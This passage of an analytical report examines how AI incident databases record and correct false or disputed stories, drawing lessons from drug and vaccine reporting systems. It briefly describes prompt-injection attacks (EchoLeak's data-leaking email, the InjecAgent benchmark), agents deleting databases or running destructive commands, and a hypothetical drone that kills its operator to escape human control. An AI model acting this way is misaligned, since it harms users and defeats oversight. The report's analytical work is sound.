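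At best, the merging step would attach the correction to the old record. Late articles are sometimes added this way. In the Blanchard record, 12 of the 21 articles date from 10 or 11 days after the first, probably because the models matched a second wave of coverage, this time in Arabic, to the same story. But those articles repeated the original account. Even if a correction were attached, it would appear below the summary that o3-mini wrote when the record entered the monitor, and the agent would still be blamed in that summary.

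A new vote would probably not help, because there would be one correction against eight original articles. The result is also unclear if corrections outnumber the original articles. An event is supposed to take the most common label among its articles, but the OECD says that an event becomes "unrelated" if none of its articles describes an incident or hazard. On a strict reading, one uncorrected article could keep a false record in the monitor.

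The OECD's description mentions neither a step for withdrawing records nor withdrawal notices. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which could correct some early news reports. It is also developing a public submission process that follows its 29-criteria reporting framework. Both plans were already in the September 2025 text.

### The Agent Incident Registry: a source and a quotation

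Kumar and colleagues admit an event only if it involves something specific to agents, such as the use of software tools or authority a person has delegated. They exclude deepfakes, biased outputs and cases where someone merely talked a chatbot into saying forbidden things.

The team searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records, the press and other incident databases, and found 602 candidates. To find duplicates, they looked for shared identifiers, sources or quotations, matching companies and dates, and similar titles. A curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, which they froze for analysis on 5 September 2026. They quarantined another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source for them, and excluded these from all the statistics.

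Each admitted record needs at least one retrieved source and a verbatim quotation that establishes the event or the vulnerability. Kumar and colleagues prefer a source close to the event, such as the company, the researcher who found the flaw, a court or a regulator. If the original source is unavailable, they can use a secondary report and grade the record "medium confidence". Thirty records have this grade, and the other 457 are "high confidence".

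These grades are a form of evidence status, which the AI Incident Database lacks, but they mostly describe how close the source is to the event, so a company's self-serving account can earn a high grade. *AIR*, Enkrypt AI's page about the registry, calls it "a verified registry". Kumar and colleagues write more carefully that a retrieved quotation establishes only "that a source made a claim".

In the logistics case, the employee's post would probably satisfy the rule while it stayed online, so the claim could enter the registry even though the agent was not at fault. If the employee, fearing dismissal, deleted the post before a curator retrieved it, the claim would go into quarantine even if it were true. The rule is good at excluding untraceable rumours and lets later researchers check the exact words that justified a record, but it is much less effective against false stories with working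 links.

Quarantining a submission is still better than rejecting it. Enkrypt AI promises on its *Submit an incident* page that a submission that fails the check is "quarantined, not quietly dropped", so a curator can admit it later if a source turns up.

### Corrections, and who makes them

Every record has a permanent identifier, such as AIR-2025-0061 for the case in which a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database. The curators never reuse an identifier. When they merge two records, the old identifier becomes an alias for the surviving record's identifier. They correct records in place, note where each correction came from, and review the live registry weekly for corrections and missing sources. The frozen version of 5 September stays separate, so other researchers can reproduce the published figures after a record changes.

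Kumar and colleagues do not set out a procedure for withdrawing a record whose central claim proves false, but they have a label that could be used for this. They tagged two records "not AI" and left them visible. If the logistics firm's logs showed that the agent was not responsible, a curator could do the same with that record and explain why. The two tagged records still count towards the total of 487, though they are excluded from the analysis of generative AI systems, so a researcher counting AI failures would have to filter them out.

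The curators also have a commercial interest. All five authors work for Anaconda, a software company. Anaconda (2026) announced on 4 August that it had acquired Enkrypt AI, the AI security firm whose website hosts the registry. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which creates a conflict of interest in what they collect and how they classify it. Enkrypt AI reserves all rights in the data and asks people to contact it before reusing them, but says an open licence will come with the paper.

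According to its front page, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* classifies a successful attack on a live system as a demonstration unless somebody suffered real consequences. This central rule works against the company's incentive to exaggerate, since it sells protection for agents and benefits when they look dangerous. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. Reddy and Gujral (2026) called this a "real-world" exploit in the title of their paper *EchoLeak*, but the registry classifies it as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer.

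The conflict matters more when someone disputes a record. Kumar and colleagues planned a correction process independent of their employer, but it was not running when they froze the data. A company that objected to its record would have had to appeal to that employer, which might be selling a rival product. The quality of the labels also has little independent evidence behind it. One curator assigned or settled the first set of labels. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the curator's choices, so nobody knows how often two people working separately would have agreed.

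### Why 38% is not the risk of using an agent

The registry separates the harm an event caused from how the event became public, which Kumar and colleagues divide into four categories. "In the wild" means an attack or attempt that someone observed in real use. A safety failure has no attacker. In a responsible disclosure, somebody reports a vulnerability in a product. In a research demonstration, researchers produce the failure themselves.

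| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The 38% in the last row depends mostly on how many records of each kind the registry happens to contain, so it is not the chance that an agent failure causes harm. If security researchers published another 200 vulnerabilities and two of them involved real harm, the overall share would fall to 27%, although agents would be no safer. Without any responsible disclosures, it would be 63%.

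The choice of sources has a similar effect. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action itself, 24% involved real harm. The largest group of these 336 records came from one security researcher's website, and most records in that group involved no harm. When Kumar and colleagues removed that group, the share involving real harm rose to 31%. When they removed the ten largest sources, it rose to 40%.

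None of these percentages measures the risk of running an agent, because the registry has no denominator. Even the 95% for safety failures is probably far too high an estimate of how often such failures do harm. Only five of the 92 did no harm, whereas most of the hospital incidents that Wei and Heim cite did none. Hospitals and software companies differ, but the most likely explanation is that people seldom publish an agent's near misses. Kumar and colleagues themselves note that safeguards that work are rarely reported.

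The same problem can create a convincing but false link between autonomy and harm. In those 336 records, real harm occurred in 8% of cases involving simple assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. But most of the assistant cases were responsible disclosures, while more than half of the fully autonomous cases were safety failures or attacks in the wild. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the figures for the whole registry, giving each level of autonomy the same mix of categories, they got 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents. Some of the groups behind the adjusted figures contain only one or two records, so they don't show that autonomy is harmless.

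A few records show why the cause of disclosure and the presence of harm need separate fields. In one research demonstration, code controlled by the researchers ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented. A record that classified this only as a demonstration would have omitted the people affected.

The registry is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases that tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Every case in the benchmark involves an attacker, but the registry includes 92 safety failures without one, including agents that ran destructive commands or published things nobody had asked them to publish. These cases are enough to show that testing agents only against attackers misses some kinds of failure, even if those failures are rare.

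### AIAAIC: incidents and controversies

The AIAAIC Repository has a wider scope than either registry. AIAAIC describes it as a public-interest collection of "incidents and controversies" driven by or relating to AI, algorithms and automation, so its scope extends to simple algorithms that few people would call AI and to disputes in which nobody has shown any harm. According to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* catalogue entry, it began in June 2019 as a private project to understand the reputational risks of AI. This may be why it includes controversies, since an accusation can damage a company's reputation whether or not it is true.

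Kumar and colleagues describe AIAAIC's curation as manual, and AIAAIC invites complaints as well as suggestions. Its data are open to reuse under its terms, though in 2024 it reserved its data on impacts for premium members. The records have been fairly brief. *Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 comparison of incident databases, lists only a year for an AIAAIC entry, which is too coarse to show whether the entry came before or after a correction. The AI Incident Database had fields for a beginning and an end date.

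Because AIAAIC also admits controversies, it could reasonably keep a record of a reported AI incident that turned out not to be one. If the logs showed that a script had deleted the logistics firm's data, there would have been no AI incident, but there would still have been a public controversy about AI. A researcher counting AI failures would have to know to leave that record out.

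## Three AI stories that were later reversed

The logistics firm's lost data is an invented case, but well-known AI stories have fallen apart in much the same way. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel described a simulation that had never taken place. In 2021 police in Texas said that nobody had been driving a Tesla when it crashed, and investigators later found that it had a drunk driver. In 2025 the MIT Sloan School of Management withdrew a paper that attributed about 80% of ransomware attacks to AI. (In a ransomware attack, criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment.)

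| Story | First claim | Who corrected it, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force drone | 26 May 2023 | The colonel and the conference host, 2 June 2023 | 7 days |
| Tesla crash in Spring, Texas | By 19 April 2021 | US crash investigators, in stages from 10 May 2021 to 8 February 2023 | 3 weeks to the first contrary evidence, almost 22 months to the final report |
| AI in 80% of ransomware attacks | 10 April 2025 | MIT Sloan, after outside criticism, November 2025 | About 7 months |

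### A thought experiment told as a test

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a rogue drone at a summit of the Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body, on 23–24 May 2023. He said that an AI drone was learning in simulation to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and that a human operator could approve or forbid each strike. In his account, the drone had learned that destroying the sites was its main objective, so it killed the operator who kept forbidding strikes. According to DefenseScoop (2023), Hamilton said that after its trainers taught it not to kill the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower the operator used to control it.

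The society included the story in a report on its website, which Cointelegraph dates to 26 May. Social media users picked it up around 1 June. On 2 June the society added a notice saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Full Fact quotes the notice in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. The Air Force also denied running any such test. Tuquero (2023) reported in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* that Hamilton still considered the scenario possible.

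Because Hamilton's correction withdrew the evidence, researchers can't count the story as an observed failure. A thought experiment can still explain why it is reasonable to worry that a system trained towards a single objective will treat human control as an obstacle. Stratton and Kehrt point out that the correction did not rule out such behaviour in future.

The officer responsible for the relevant tests had told the story in public, and his hosts had published his words, so it could have met the Agent Incident Registry's requirement for a retrievable source and a verbatim quotation. Somebody had to ask the Air Force whether the simulation had happened, because checking the source would not have exposed the mistake.

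Some retellings went further than Hamilton had. In May 2026 a copy of TweakTown's *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise* still had that headline, although nobody died even in Hamilton's original account. The article mentions a simulation, so an editor or a language model that relied on the headline would make a much worse error than one that read the whole article.

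Web searches turn up no page about the story in the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor or AIAAIC. Search engines do not index every record, so this is only weak evidence that no page exists. Under its current rules, the AI Incident Database would probably not have counted the story as an incident even if it had been true, because a simulation that harms nobody outside it is a test result. The OECD could have called it a hazard both before and after the correction removed the evidence for it, because the OECD's hazards include forecasts of harm.

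### A real crash, but no Autopilot

On the evening of 17 April 2021, a 2019 Tesla Model S left a residential road in Spring, a suburb of Houston, hit a tree and caught fire. Both occupants died. Constable Mark Herman said authorities were certain nobody had been driving, because they had found one man in the front passenger seat and the other in the back. Associated Press' *In fatal Tesla crash, ‘no one’ was driving, investigators say* (2021) noted that it was unclear whether the car's driver-assistance system had been on.

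Other evidence pointed towards Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. According to a news article saved in the AI Incident Database, the men's wives had heard them talking about it minutes before the crash. Tesla's executives replied within days that somebody may have been in the driver's seat, and they were right, although the company had an obvious interest in saying so.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, took much longer to establish what had happened. The NTSB (2021) reported on 10 May that a security camera at the owner's home had filmed him getting into the driver's seat. Its tests showed that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was not available on that stretch of road, although Traffic Aware Cruise Control, which controls speed, could be switched on. On 21 October the NTSB (2021) concluded from damage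 to the steering wheel and data from the car's recorder that both the driver's seat and the passenger seat had been occupied at the time of the crash.

The driver's seat was empty because the driver had apparently moved to the back after the impact, according to the NTSB's final report, *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire*, issued on 8 February 2023. The report gives the probable cause as excessive speed and loss of control, due to alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines. The driver's blood alcohol was almost twice the Texas legal limit (Krisher, 2023, *Deadly Texas Tesla crash mystery solved*).

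Investigators also ruled out cruise control. It could reach only about 30 mph on that road, but the car had reached 67 mph. Electrek's *Tesla is cleared in highly publicized fatal crash* quotes the NTSB's conclusion that the system "was not engaged during the crash trip". Shepardson and Jin report that the NTSB found no use of Autopilot while this owner had the car.

Two men died in a Tesla, and the police correctly described the position of their bodies. But the police wrongly inferred how the bodies got there, which is why an ordinary drink-driving crash became an AI story.

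The AI Incident Database's *Incident 337* still has the title "Tesla Model S on ACC Crashed into Tree in Texas, Killing Two People". ACC is adaptive cruise control, which the NTSB ruled out. Only the description adds "reportedly". In April 2026 the record had nine reports, all from 2021 and none from the NTSB. Several cover Tesla's denial, so a reader would see a dispute between the police and the company without learning how it ended. In August 2026, three and a half years after the final report, the database's *William Varner* page, named after one of the victims, still gave the same title and description.

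Judging by the record's number, editors probably opened it in 2022, after the NTSB had published its first findings. Those findings showed only that cruise control could work on the road, not that the driver had used it. Under the database's current guide, editors should revise or remove a record when they can no longer support its claim that AI was involved, but this depends on someone noticing the new evidence.

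The error also affected a classification built on the record. A machine-generated label from the MIT taxonomy puts the crash under "Overreliance and unsafe use" and lists a human as the main cause. A researcher studying drivers who trust automation too much could therefore include this crash by mistake, even though the driver was not using automation.

Web searches found no OECD or AIAAIC record of the Spring crash, but a more recent crash in the same county shows how the OECD monitor can handle such a correction. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The explanation in the OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Kills Woman in Texas Home* (2026) calls the death "directly linked" to the car operating under Autopilot.

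According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (15 July 2026), the driver had switched on a system called Full Self Driving (Supervised) but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to the floor. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed. In late November the OECD's record still had the original account. The NTSB issued its findings 26 days after the crash, well after the four days in which the OECD normally adds articles.

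The Katy record needs correcting, but there is no reason yet to withdraw it, because the driver had engaged an AI system and the NTSB has not determined the probable cause. In the Spring crash, investigators found that driver assistance was not in use. A database that could only keep or delete records would have to treat the two crashes alike or wait for the final report on Katy, which could take many months.

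### How whole gangs became "AI-driven" attacks

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,811 ransomware attacks and linked 2,272 of them (80.83%) to "AI-enabled" criminal groups. The executive summary contains a stronger claim, that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Two of the four authors worked at MIT Sloan and two at Safe Security, a security company.

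The number comes from adding up all the attacks by eight groups:

815 (LockBit) + 548 (RansomHub) + 314 (Akira) + 189 (ALPHV/BlackCat) + 155 (BlackBasta) + 93 (Cactus) + 84 (DragonForce) + 74 (Funksec) = 2,272

2,272 ÷ 2,811 = 80.83%

Siegel and colleagues classified groups as AI-enabled and then counted all of those groups' attacks, whether or not anyone had found AI in them. The share of attacks counted as AI-enabled therefore depends on a few yes-or-no decisions about groups. Reclassifying LockBit alone would reduce the share from 81% to 52%, and reclassifying RansomHub as well would reduce it to 32%.

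The evidence behind at least one of those decisions looks weak. For Akira, Siegel and colleagues cite a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". They use this prediction to support counting 314 attacks that they place in 2023 and 2024. The paper also swaps the figures for ALPHV and BlackBasta between its text and its table, a smaller sign of haste that doesn't affect the total.

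MIT Sloan promoted the finding in a blog post, and other outlets repeated it. On 11 September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". The article presented an uncertain classification of eight groups as a fact about more than 2,000 attacks.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who tracks many of these groups, objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost all the major ones as using AI. According to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, Beaumont also noted that the paper treated Emotet, an old malware operation, as AI-driven. Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, agreed with the criticism. In November 2025 MIT Sloan removed the paper and gave the blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine.

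The ransomware attacks were real, and some criminals do use AI, but the withdrawal did not establish what share of them involved AI. Beaumont, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, cited data from companies that respond to attacks, which showed that attackers usually got in through stolen credentials and unpatched devices. This is good evidence that the way attackers got in had not changed radically, but weaker evidence about whether they used AI for other tasks, such as translating a ransom note. Attackers' use of AI may have grown a great deal since then, but later growth cannot justify a figure for 2023 and 2024.

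Web searches found no record of the 80% claim in any of the three databases. The AI Incident Database requires a specific event, so a percentage should not qualify. The OECD monitor admits such figures, from the Bitdefender survey and from other sources. The OECD's *AI-Powered Cyber Attacks Cause Real-World Harm and Challenge IT Defenses Globally* (2024) is based on a survey of more than 800 IT managers, 51% of whom reported AI-powered attacks. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cybercrime Causes 389% Surge in Ransomware Victims* (2026) records a figure from the security company Fortinet and attributes the rise to criminals' use of AI tools. The summary doesn't give the number of victims whose attackers used such tools.

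A false aggregate claim is harder to correct than a false report of a single event. A journalist can get the logs from one firm, but nobody can easily recheck 2,811 attacks on different organisations. Critics of the MIT paper had to challenge its method instead. If an aggregate claim gets into a database, its record should at least link to the method, so that editors can withdraw the record if the method proves unsound.

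MIT Sloan and the Royal Aeronautical Society also corrected themselves differently. The society reissued its post with a correction, so people who followed an old link could see what had changed. MIT Sloan took the paper down. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* called this a forced withdrawal, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* said the criticism had "temporarily" forced the school to pull the report. A dated withdrawal notice with a reason would have shown which description was right.

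Older articles still contained the claim after it was withdrawn. TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* still opened with the 80% figure in March 2026, although TechRadar had covered the withdrawal, and Sivesind's article still opened with it in July.

### How often people cite retracted papers

Scientific publishing has the best data on whether corrections reach the people who need them. When a journal retracts a paper, it normally publishes a notice, so researchers can check whether later authors mention the retraction.

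*Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) examined citations to retracted work in biomedicine. It found 169,434 citations to 7,813 retracted papers indexed in PubMed, a database of medical literature. Where full text was freely available, it also examined the wording around 48,134 citations. Of these, 13,252 were made after the retraction, and only 722 of those (5.4%) acknowledged it. Authors generally cited the papers in the same way as before, though they stopped citing old retracted papers over time.

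Authors who cite a retracted paper without mentioning the retraction often seem to accept its findings. Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017), in *Post retraction citations in context*, classified 238 documents that cited retracted articles and found that the vast majority did so positively, despite clear notices on the publisher's site. They selected retracted articles with more than ten recent citations, so their sample favours work that was still popular.

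Some of these authors may have finished writing before the retraction. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* covered 408 retracted documents, and 47.2% of their 5,693 citations came in a later year than the retraction, so that explanation is less likely there. The count doesn't distinguish approving citations from critical ones.

*Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, a 2024 systematic review, found that 621 of 792 retracted papers, or 78%, received at least one citation after retraction. About 30% of the 792 received more citations after retraction than before. The growing number of citations is weak evidence for the review's claim that retraction did not reduce them. A running total can only go up, and a paper retracted soon after publication has had little time to collect citations beforehand. A fairer test would compare retracted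 papers with similar unretracted ones.

The 5.4% figure does not measure how many people would overlook a correction to an incident record. Authors choose papers one at a time and may cite a copy they saved years ago, while people who study AI incidents often download an entire database and count its records. This gives incident databases an advantage, because an editor who marks a record as withdrawn can remove it from every later analysis that filters on that mark. The mark has to be in a field that software can read, because a note at the bottom of a page would be easy to miss in a download of thousands of records.

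In other respects the retraction studies are probably too optimistic a guide. They cover papers that a journal had already found unreliable and publicly marked. Incident 337 has no such mark, so even a careful reader who relied on the record alone would not learn that the NTSB had ruled out cruise control. The studies did not compare papers with and without notices, so they cannot show how much difference a notice would make. They do show that a notice is not enough if people can use the old claim without seeing the notice.

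A false story can also be submitted to an incident database more than once, a problem that journals mostly avoid. Somebody who finds the TweakTown headline today could send it to a database in good faith. If the editors had deleted an earlier record of the drone story, they might have to investigate it from the beginning. A withdrawal notice under the old identifier would let them recognise the story and attach the article to the existing record.

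## Vaccine, drug and medical device reports: admit first, investigate later

Medical regulators admit most reports before anyone knows whether the product caused the harm. They also handle far more reports than any AI database does. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases when it announced a replacement for them in 2026. VAERS holds US reports about vaccines, FAERS holds reports about drugs, and MAUDE holds reports about medical devices. EudraVigilance is the European Union's database for medicines.

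One reason to admit reports first is that a single case often can't show whether a drug caused harm. If a patient has a seizure two days after starting a new drug, the doctor can't tell whether the drug caused it, because some people have seizures anyway. Only a comparison of many patients can show whether it did, and nobody would think to make one if doctors waited for proof before reporting.

### VAERS and the Incredible Hulk

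The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, runs VAERS with the FDA. Patients, parents, doctors and manufacturers can all file reports. According to VAERS, they don't have to prove that the vaccine caused the event, and a report generally confirms only that the event happened some time after vaccination.

Staff concentrate their checks on serious cases, such as deaths and hospital stays, and seek medical records for them. According to an archived CDC page from 2012, *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, each reporter received an identification number to use when adding information later. Staff also followed up on selected serious cases 60 days and one year after vaccination to see whether the patient had recovered.

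These checks can establish that a patient was ill, but seldom why. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Adverse Events Reporting System* explains that the two agencies can look for the cause using other sources, including the Vaccine Safety Datalink. Researchers can use records from this network of healthcare organisations to compare vaccinated people with unvaccinated ones.

For years outsiders saw little of what the follow-up found. According to CDC's *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, government analysts worked with updated data, including corrections and details from medical records, while the public data contained only the initial report. An outside researcher could therefore count a case that the government's analysts had already corrected. The agencies narrowed this gap on 8 May 2025, when CDC's *VAERS Event Details* announced that the public files, which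 had held only the first report for each patient, vaccine and dose, would also include secondary reports. Researchers now have more information, but they must take care not to count the same patient twice.

The best-known false report in VAERS came from James Laidler, an anaesthetist who reported in 2004 that a flu vaccine had made his muscles grow, turned his skin green and changed him into the Incredible Hulk. Vice's *Anti-Vaxxers Misuse Federal Data to Falsely Claim COVID Vaccines Are Dangerous* recounts that he wanted to show why people should be careful with VAERS data. The report entered the database. By Laidler's account, somebody from VAERS then contacted him because the reaction was unusual, discussed the system's limits with him and asked for permission to delete the report. He agreed, but believed that the report would have stayed in the database if he had refused.

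Requiring the reporter's permission to withdraw a report is a poor rule, since anyone who meant to mislead would refuse. The report also stood out because it was absurd. A made-up report of a seizure would probably have attracted much less attention, though a single one would have made little difference among thousands of real reports. A coordinated campaign is a bigger danger. Tom Shimabukuro, a CDC vaccine safety official, acknowledged in NewsGuard's *How a well-meaning U.S. government database fuels dangerous vaccine misinformation* that people could organise to flood the system, though he thought this was rare.

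The CDC guards against false reports without keeping out honest reporters. Its staff may review a report that looks fabricated before adding it, and knowingly filing a false report is a federal crime. Volunteer AI databases can copy the review but not the criminal penalty.

### Fifteen reports about RotaShield

RotaShield was the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. The FDA licensed it on 31 August 1998. By 7 July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides into another. The CDC published the cases nine days later and recommended postponing further doses. The doctor Jake Scott recalls in a CIDRAP opinion piece, *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, that the CDC described the evidence as suggesting a causal link but not establishing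 one. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October.

Infants had received about 1.5 million doses by the start of June, and the CDC estimated that chance alone would produce 14 to 16 cases in the week after a dose, so 15 reported cases were not alarming in themselves. But doctors report only a fraction of cases to VAERS, so the true number was probably well above 15, and most of the infants in the reports had fallen ill within a week of vaccination. The trials before licensing had also hinted at a risk, with five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 others, though that difference could easily have been chance.

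In *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine*, Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001) confirmed the link to the vaccine with a case-control study, comparing 429 infants who had the condition with 1,763 who did not. The odds of intussusception were about 22 times as high 3 to 14 days after the first dose. They estimated that the vaccine caused one case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated, and later reviews settled on roughly one in 10,000. At that rate, a trial of 10,000 vaccinated infants would be expected to produce about one extra case, which is why the problem came to light only after the vaccine was on sale.

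Scott points out that the 15 reports were enough to justify a pause without anyone having to treat them as confirmed injuries. The comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated infants then tested whether the vaccine was responsible. AI databases also accept unconfirmed reports, but they have no comparable way to test them. If 15 firms reported that the same coding agent had deleted their data, no agency would have existing records for comparing firms that used the agent with similar firms that didn't.

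### Finding a signal without a denominator

According to CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, the number of people who received a vaccine is usually unknown, although COVID-19 vaccines were an exception during the emergency. Without it, analysts can't calculate a rate, so they compare reports with other reports. The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, measures whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports for one product than of the reports for all other products. It uses four counts:

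| | Reports of the event | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| The product in question | a | b |
| All other products | c | d |

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Suppose a drug has 200 reports, and 10 of them describe liver failure. Among 10,000 reports for other drugs, 50 describe liver failure. Then a is 10, b is 190, c is 50 and d is 9,950:

PRR = (10 / 200) / (50 / 10,000) = 0.05 / 0.005 = 10

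Liver failure is ten times as common among this drug's reports as among the others. That doesn't mean it is ten times as likely in patients who take the drug, because the formula leaves out patients who stayed well.

Now suppose that a news story about the drug's bitter taste prompts 800 people to send in complaints about it. The count b rises to 990:

PRR = (10 / 1,000) / (50 / 10,000) = 0.01 / 0.005 = 2

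The drug is as dangerous as before, but the signal has almost disappeared. Evans, Waller and Davis proposed a widely used screening rule in 2001, under which analysts look more closely at a drug if it has at least three reports of the event, a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of at least 2 and a result that chance is unlikely to explain. One more complaint about the taste would lower this drug's PRR below 2, and it would no longer meet the rule.

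Irrelevant reports do this damage only when they are spread unevenly across products. If people had sent in trivial complaints about every drug and both totals had grown fivefold, the shares would be 10 in 1,000 and 50 in 50,000, and the PRR would still be 10. A loose admission rule therefore harms this kind of analysis less than a burst of publicity about a single product does.

Duplicates can push the ratio the other way. Take a second drug with 200 reports, only one of which describes liver failure. Its share is the same as that of the other drugs, so its PRR is 1. If the patient, the doctor, the hospital and the manufacturer all report that one illness, and nobody merges the reports, the drug has four reports of liver failure out of 203:

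PRR = (4 / 203) / (50 / 10,000) = 3.9

One illness, which may have had nothing to do with the drug, now passes the screening rule.

An analyst could use the PRR on AI incidents without knowing how many people use each system. For example, they could check whether data loss makes up a larger share of the records for one coding agent than for the others. But most AI products have only a handful of records, so one viral story or unmerged duplicate could determine the result.

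### Four facts that make a valid report

European rules ask for slightly more than VAERS does. Before a drug company or national regulator sends a case to EudraVigilance, which the European Medicines Agency runs, it must have four things:

- an identifiable reporter;
- an identifiable patient;
- at least one suspected medicine;
- at least one suspected adverse reaction.

A patient's initials, age or sex can be enough to make them "identifiable", as long as there is reason to believe that a real person exists. If one of the four is missing, the company keeps the case in its own files and tries to find out more.

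The four elements don't have to prove that the medicine caused the event. The reporter only has to suspect it, and when a doctor or patient reports an event unprompted, the rules presume that they do unless they say otherwise. In the invented logistics case, the employee's post would pass an AI version of this test if somebody could trace its author, because it names a victim, an agent and a loss. A rumour that "AI wiped some company's servers" would fail. The test is far quicker to apply than the AI Incident Database's five questions, and it would remove most reports that nobody could follow up.

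### Cancelling a report without erasing it

Companies and regulators exchange drug reports in an international format called E2B, and the FDA built its drug database around it. Each case has a worldwide identification number that stays the same however often the case changes.

Senders submit a follow-up when they learn something new about the patient, an amendment when they find a mistake in the earlier report, such as a wrong code, and a nullification when the whole case turns out to be void. They file amendments and nullifications under the original number and state a reason. Analysts leave a nullified case out of their calculations, but it stays in the database so that auditors can see what the sender first reported and why they cancelled it. The CVE vulnerability catalogue treats the numbers of rejected records in much the same way.

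European guidance is strict about which discoveries justify a nullification. The last column gives a rough equivalent for the logistics firm:

| What the sender learns | What the sender does | Equivalent in the logistics case |
|---|---|---|
| The patient never took the medicine | Nullifies the case | Nobody was running the agent |
| The reaction never happened | Nullifies the case | The firm never lost any data |
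| The case duplicates another | Nullifies one and updates the other | Two records cover the same deletion |
| The sender chose the wrong code | Amends the case | An editor chose the wrong type of harm |
| The reporter no longer blames the medicine | Sends a follow-up, and the case stays | The firm now suspects a clean-up script |

The last row is the most useful for AI. Reporters can wrongly clear a drug as well as wrongly blame it, and a pattern may become visible only after many doctors have each dismissed their own case as coincidence. If databases deleted a case whenever its reporter changed their mind, they would lose such patterns.

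Computer logs can sometimes establish a cause more conclusively than a doctor's opinion can. While the logistics firm only suspects that the script deleted the data, an AI database should keep the record and note the doubt. Once the logs prove it, the record is more like a report about a patient who never took the medicine, and an editor could safely nullify it. Designers of international AI reporting standards could copy the nullification field almost unchanged.

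### Versions and duplicates in the FDA's drug database

The FDA's drug database, FAERS, keeps successive versions of a case. If a company reports case 12345678 and later sends the patient's hospital records, the first report is version 1 and the second is version 2. The files that researchers download join the case number and version number into one identifier, so the two versions appear as 123456781 and 123456782.

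The FDA releases the raw data in quarterly files that are not cumulative. A researcher who joins several quarters together can easily end up with both versions of the same case, and has to clean the data in three steps:

1. Group the reports by case number and keep only the latest version of each.
2. Remove the cases on the FDA's deletion lists, which have accompanied the quarterly files since 2019.
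3. Look for the same illness under different case numbers, by comparing details such as age, sex, country, dates, drugs and reactions.

A computer can do the first two steps without judgement. The third is much harder, because a patient and a manufacturer may describe the same illness differently, and two patients of the same age may have the same common reaction. Matching that is too loose deletes real cases, but if it is too strict, it leaves in duplicates like those that raised the second drug's PRR to 3.9.

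Like a withdrawal notice, the FDA's deletion lists let anyone with an old download remove cases that the FDA or a company has since deleted. But they give only case numbers, so readers can't tell whether a deleted case was a false report or a merged duplicate. The AI Incident Database could publish a similar list with almost no effort, and could improve on the FDA's by adding a column for the reason.

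### What companies must report about medical devices

Vaccine and drug reports mostly begin with somebody falling ill, but US rules for medical devices also require reports of many near misses. According to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, a manufacturer must report when it learns that one of its devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if the same malfunction would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. A volunteer database cannot compel such reports.

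The rules are also meant to make reporting less risky for companies. A report doesn't count as an admission that the device caused the event, and the company may deny that it did. This removes one reason for a company's lawyers to argue over whether an event must be reported, though people can still sue.

The FDA receives more than two million medical device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*, and creates a separate record for each source. If a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient all report the same event, the FDA's MAUDE database will contain four records of it.

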